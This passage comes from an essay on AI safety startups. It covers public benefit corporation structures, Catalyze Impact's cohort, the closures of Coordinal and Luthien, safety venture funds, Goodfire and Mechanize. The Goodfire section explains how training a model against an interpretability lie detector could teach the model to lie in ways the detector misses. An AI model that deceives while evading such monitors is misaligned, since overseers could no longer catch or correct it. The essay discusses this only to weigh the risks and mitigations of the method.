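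A commenter on BlueDot's essay said that safety companies "almost inevitably devolve into making things worse". Someone replying for BlueDot agreed that Anthropic was now clearly accelerating frontier AI development, but thought there were too few examples to establish a pattern. They added that because so much more money was going into capabilities than into safety, people should look for projects that might do a great deal of good, even if some carry a risk of harm.

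Two frontier labs are a poor guide to how a monitoring company will behave, but they matter more than their number suggests because harm can be as unevenly distributed as venture returns. If nineteen safety startups each do a little good and the twentieth becomes a frontier lab, the harm it does may determine whether the whole effort was worthwhile. In another forum exchange, one commenter said that the downside was as unlimited as the upside. The reply was that a startup would struggle to do that much damage unless it became a new frontier lab or a toxic advocacy group. Kran and Vaidheeswaran's condition that safety startups should not compete with the labs would rule out the first possibility, for as long as the founders kept to it.

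### Whether a public benefit corporation protects the mission

Ho's recommendation that safety startups become public benefit corporations (PBCs) had support among AE Studio's readers, one of whom wanted every purpose-driven company to be a PBC. AE Studio's chief executive agreed but called such companies "B corps". The reader pointed out that B Corp status is a voluntary private certification and probably a poor use of a founder's time, whereas the PBC form places legal duties on directors.

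In the discussion of Apollo's conversion, a commenter asked why it had bothered to convert. The chief executive of an ordinary company can already justify a decision that looks unprofitable by saying it will help the business in the long term, as Ben & Jerry's did, and founders can choose sympathetic directors. The commenter also believed that PBC status made a company slightly less attractive to investors. Someone from Fulcrum Research, another safety startup, replied that no investor had seemed to care when Fulcrum raised its first money, and thought the same was true of Theorem Labs. The experience of two young companies doesn't show how investors would react later, when much more money is at stake.

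The effect of becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC) also depends on a company's starting structure, since a non-profit has no shareholders to satisfy. For OpenAI, PBC status was a way to give investors more weight. When it announced its plan to turn its for-profit arm into a PBC, in a statement quoted in *OpenAI's new structure*, the company complained that the existing arrangement did not let the board directly consider the interests of its financial backers.

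Apollo also came from the non-profit sector, and it added its own safeguard. It reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission above other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The board had three seats at the time of the conversion, so mission directors would hold one of them, or two if the board expands to six. They could raise concerns but could not win an ordinary majority vote by themselves. Apollo said it was still working on further protections.

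Luthien, another safety organisation that is becoming a PBC, has authorised a similar seat but has put off filling it and set no deadline. Its founders' shares carry seven votes each. If all other shares carry one vote, the founders keep a majority as long as they own more than an eighth of the company. This protects the mission from investors, but it doesn't stop the founders from rationalising their own departures from it.

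A commenter in the 2025 thread proposed a different limit, in which a startup sells someone else an option to buy it for $1 billion, so that its owners would gain nothing by making it worth more. Another commenter objected that OpenAI had tried something similar by capping its investors' profits. The first replied that the cap, at 100 times the investment, had encouraged OpenAI to pursue enormous returns. A $1 billion ceiling would not necessarily deter every venture fund, since a fund that paid $4 million for a fifth of the company and kept that share would still receive $200 million, fifty times its investment. But the ceiling would not relieve the pressures on a startup before it reaches that value, and a small evals firm choosing between three labs and 200 ordinary businesses would face them long before then.

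## What the incubators, funds and companies have done

### Catalyze Impact's first cohort

Catalyze Impact accepted founders of both non-profits and companies, so its first cohort is a rare record of which form founders chose when both were open to them. In its first call for interest, Catalyze argued that the field had too few organisations. It modelled itself on Charity Entrepreneurship, a programme that helps people start charities. In its 2023 funding proposal, Catalyze said that existing groups were growing too slowly to absorb the available researchers, often because growth is hard and sometimes because it would not have suited them.

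The proposal also set targets for at least 30% of the new organisations to raise more than $1 million each within a year, and for the cohort to present at least four papers at leading machine-learning conferences within two years. Catalyze thought it was unlikely to accidentally launch an organisation that sped up capabilities research more than safety. As precautions, it would select founders for their motives, help them vet investors and board members, and suggest charters that made it legally harder to abandon the mission.

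Catalyze opened applications in 2024 for a smaller programme than it had planned, with one month in London instead of two. Applicants needed a preliminary plan for a safety research organisation or had to be willing to join someone who had one. In November and December they would work together online on short projects, mainly to find out whether they could run an organisation together. Pairs who wanted to continue, and whom Catalyze thought suitable, would move to London in January. There they could consult mentors, ask for a stipend and meet donors and investors.

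More than 200 people applied, and Catalyze says eleven organisations came out of the pilot. Three of them were for-profit, according to Catalyze's introduction to the cohort. TamperSec was developing a box that fits onto existing AI servers and deletes a secret key if anyone tampers with the hardware. Governments might one day use such protection to check that a country is keeping to an AI treaty. Netholabs recorded the brain activity of mice as a step towards whole brain emulation, which AE Studio had thought ordinary venture funds would be too impatient to back. The third company, a public benefit corporation that had not yet announced its name, was building AI agents to automate alignment research.

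The other eight were non-profits or expected to become non-profits, though three were open to being for-profit. They each asked for between $50,000 and about $700,000. TamperSec, which had hardware to develop, could use up to $2 million.

These three companies did not keep venture capital and grants as separate as Leventov had hoped. TamperSec had support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the unnamed company was open to donations as well as investments, and Netholabs welcomed grants for particular projects. At this early stage, safety companies may well compete with non-profits for the same donors.

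The unnamed company also planned to keep some of its tools private because, it said, they could be misused and secrecy would protect it from competitors. Both reasons are sensible, but an outsider would find it hard to tell which one led to a particular decision.

Catalyze set up two networks to fund new organisations. Its Seed Funding Circle is for donors who can give at least $15,000 a year to non-profits, and its Investor Network is for people and funds that can invest at least $20,000 a year in companies. Catalyze expected about two funding rounds a year. In each donors' round, members consider three to six proposals, mostly from the incubator, and can leave the decision to an independent expert. Neither network requires its members to fund anything. To attract investors, Catalyze cited Juniper Ventures' forecast for the AI assurance market, which would include TamperSec's box but probably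 not Netholabs' recordings of mice.

Participants estimated that the programme had brought their work forward by about eleven months on average. At the end of the London phase, 85% said it had been at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. Both figures are founders' guesses about what would have happened without the programme, made soon after Catalyze had helped them substantially. Catalyze turned away most of its applicants, and some of the best may have founded organisations anyway. Following up applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a rough comparison group. Without one, nobody can say how many of the eleven organisations would have existed regardless.

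Catalyze later picked out three of the organisations as promising examples. Luthien had raised nearly $190,000 through the Seed Funding Circle, Coordinal Research $110,000 and Wiser Human $15,000. To meet the 30% target, four of the eleven organisations would each have had to raise more than $1 million. These three were far short of that, but Catalyze gave the figures only a few months after the programme, so they don't settle whether the cohort met the target.

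### What happened to Luthien and Coordinal

Two of those three promising organisations stopped within about a year and a half of the programme. Both had started as non-profits and then become for-profits.

Coordinal combined the plans of two members of the cohort, the founders of the unnamed company and Lyra Research. They wanted safety researchers to be able to describe an experiment in ordinary language and have AI agents code it, run it and report the results. In 2025 Coordinal became an ordinary Delaware company, partly because grantmakers were slow to answer and partly because its founders thought a company might raise money faster. That autumn it joined an accelerator, a short programme that prepares young companies to raise investment. It found there, as the other safety startups did, that most of the safety work investors would fund was security middleware, software between an AI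 model and the people or programs that use it.

Hobbhahn had described this pull towards paying customers, but here it came from investors, when Coordinal had few if any customers. Coordinal gave up on the commercial route and went back to looking for grants. In April 2026 Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) declined to fund a $1 million budget, and Coordinal wound down.

Coordinal also had a problem that would have affected a non-profit just as much. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code kept gaining features that Coordinal had built for itself. A safety startup can find eager users and still make little difference if a much larger company is about to release the same tool.

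Luthien was building software for AI control, an approach that tries to prevent a model from doing harm even if it works against its users. It became a public benefit corporation in early 2026, mainly, it said, because it needed to move faster. Luthien said that grants moved more slowly than the market it wanted to influence, and that it was still waiting for the US tax authority to decide whether donations to it were tax-deductible. It had also joined an accelerator that required a for-profit structure.

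By the summer of 2026 Luthien's founder, Jai Dhyani, had moved on to a research project on honest cooperation between people and AI systems. The project's funding page, Separatrix's *Creating conditions for cooperative strategies to dominate adversarial ones among near-future AIs*, refers to a post-mortem on Luthien and describes its product as a free, open-source platform. The project operates under a non-profit and was funded with about $30,000 left over from Luthien.

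Most young companies fail, so these two closures are weak evidence about whether the for-profit form was a mistake. They do count against the hope that becoming a company quickly solves a shortage of grants. In the autumn of 2025, Catalyze wrote that funding existed and that the field's main shortage was of talented founders. But Coordinal had two founders with experience in safety research and spent much of its existence looking for money.

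Failures like these are also easy to miss, because many founders move on to another job without writing a post-mortem. Anyone who looks only at the companies still announcing funding rounds will therefore overestimate the chances of success. Luthien's founder did write a post-mortem. An earlier one, *retrospective lessons from the failed alignment startup*, describes a company whose founders automated business processes partly to learn where GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, fell short at strategic thinking.

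### Hackathons and company-only programmes

Apart Research's hackathon on safety startups drew 11 final entries, which was about normal for the organisation. By November 2025, Apart had run 45 hackathons with more than 5,000 participants and 485 research reports, or about 11 reports per hackathon. The startup event therefore attracted roughly as much interest as Apart's research events, which mildly supports Kran's view that the safety field had neglected business.

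The weekend event shows very little about whether the ideas would work. A team can build a prototype and sketch a sales plan in a weekend, but it can't negotiate a contract or find out whether a customer will renew. The number of sign-ups is also a poor guide to how many people would found a company, since attending a free weekend event requires little commitment.

Some of Apart's other hackathons had results that are easier to check. METR, a partner that measures what AI models can do, obtained hundreds of test tasks from one hackathon and used it to identify people to hire. Participants in another tried out Goodfire's interpretability tools. These existing organisations already knew what they needed, which a startup team has to guess.

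Kran later started an accelerator called Seldon Lab. *Founder Toolkit*, an online directory for people starting safety organisations, lists it as a 12-week programme in San Francisco for companies that have not yet raised a first full round of investment. Luthien was in Seldon's second batch, from January to April 2026. Most founders at Catalyze had chosen to be non-profits when they were free to decide, while Luthien changed its legal form partly to meet Seldon's rules. The number of for-profit safety startups therefore depends partly on what programmes will admit, so it isn't a straightforward measure of which form founders think is better for safety.

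Entrepreneur First, the partner Leventov had suggested, also started its own programme, called def/acc. The name is short for defensive acceleration, the idea of developing technologies that protect people faster than those that endanger them. TamperSec was one of the startups it supported. Defence is a wider category than AI safety and includes protection against ordinary cyberattacks and disease. This makes it easier to find customers, but a def/acc company can succeed without doing anything about the risk of losing control of AI.

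### Funds that invest in safety

Companies that come out of these programmes usually need more money, and a few venture funds specialise in AI safety. Lionheart Ventures started in 2019, and Juniper Ventures raised its first fund in 2024.

Venture fund managers mostly invest money from limited partners, who may be wealthy individuals, foundations or companies. The managers usually charge them an annual fee of around 2% and keep about a fifth of any profit. In return, the managers owe them a serious attempt to earn what the fund's agreement promises. Unless that agreement says otherwise, a manager can't accept a poor return just because a product would make the world safer.

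A safety-focused fund has to find companies whose success would reduce the risks from AI and that have some chance of growing large enough to cover the fund's losses on its failed investments. A small firm that does excellent safety evaluations for three frontier labs might clearly reduce those risks but never grow large enough. A firm that helps thousands of businesses with routine compliance might earn the fund a large return while doing little for safety.

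Juniper invests only in AI assurance, but it defines the term so broadly that fitting the definition does little to ensure that a company passes the first test. The managers still have to judge each company at a very early stage, when it may have only a prototype and a few founders.

DNV, which is backing Juniper's second fund, is a Norwegian company best known for classifying ships and certifying industrial equipment. Because it sells assurance, it may value early knowledge of the market as well as a financial return. Its business also depends on a reputation for careful testing, so it is probably a more patient and sympathetic backer than an investor with no connection to safety.

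Juniper also holds a stake in Apollo Research. Apollo's mission directors are there to protect its purpose, while Juniper's managers have to consider the interests of DNV and their other backers. The two sides may agree for years, but they could disagree if a frontier lab offered to buy Apollo, or if Apollo started to earn far more from a monitoring product for ordinary businesses than from its work on the most advanced models.

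### Goodfire

Goodfire, the interpretability company that Ho runs, is the clearest evidence that investors will put large sums into this kind of research. In February 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The round was about twice what Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together gave to AI safety in 2023. Anthropic had invested in an earlier round.

Goodfire sells tools and research that help organisations understand and change what happens inside their AI models. A customer can look for the internal features behind a particular behaviour, then strengthen or suppress them. Goodfire worked with the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, to study what Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, had learned about living things. Such contracts can pay for better interpretability methods, some of which may transfer to more worrying models, although discoveries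 about DNA do not themselves make AI less dangerous.

Goodfire has also published research that others can use. It released sparse autoencoders for versions of Meta's Llama and for DeepSeek's R1. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which correspond to something recognisable, such as a language or a topic. Goodfire's researchers have also worked on splitting a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, into simpler parts. Safety researchers elsewhere benefit from this work without paying for it, so Goodfire's revenue understates the work's value to them.

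Safety researchers disagree about using interpretability to shape training. Goodfire has promoted this as a way to design models more deliberately, for example by using signals from inside a model to teach it not to make things up. Some researchers object that this could ruin the tools people will need to catch a dangerous model.

Suppose a detector looks for features associated with lying, and training penalises the model whenever the detector finds them. The model can improve its score by lying less or by learning to lie in a way the detector misses. In the second case, the model still lies, but the detector no longer shows it. Developers can reduce this danger by running the detector on a frozen copy of the model, whose internal workings training cannot change, and by keeping some detectors out of training as a check. The model may still learn to produce text that fools the frozen copy.

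Only testing can show how often this happens, and the technique may turn out to be safe for some faults and dangerous for others. A company has a stronger reason than a non-profit to find out by trying it on products, because customers will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes today, while a spoiled detector would harm whoever later relied on it. Goodfire's valuation reflects what investors expect the company to earn, not which side is right about training or how much the company has reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

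### Mechanize

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who had worked at the non-profit Epoch, announced Mechanize in April 2025. Epoch studies trends in AI, such as how fast the computing power used in training is growing, and many people in AI safety relied on its research. Mechanize's stated aim was to make it possible to automate all work, and it was never a safety company.

Mechanize sells simulated working environments to companies that train AI models. An agent gets a task that a software engineer might do, and a program grades the result. A lab can use the grades to measure how capable its agent is or to train it to do the task better. Customers buy the environments to speed up progress in capabilities. AE Studio's reply that a safety startup's effect on capabilities would be negligible was about accidental side effects, so it doesn't apply to Mechanize.

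People in the safety community objected to the aim because they thought AI was already advancing faster than anyone could make it safe. They also objected because the founders came from Epoch, which had received money from Open Philanthropy. Critics felt that donors who wanted to reduce the risks from AI had paid for expertise that was now being used to speed up its development. The founders, by contrast, thought a sudden AI takeover was unlikely and expected automation to make the world enormously richer.

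Mechanize is poor evidence of mission drift because the company never had a safety mission. It fits better with Habryka's worry about the businesses that attract people who expect powerful AI soon, since Epoch's staff had spent years studying what makes AI improve.

Hobbhahn has also warned about training environments. An evals company already employs people who can invent realistic tasks and write programs to grade them, so it could start selling training environments, as Mechanize does, without hiring many new staff.
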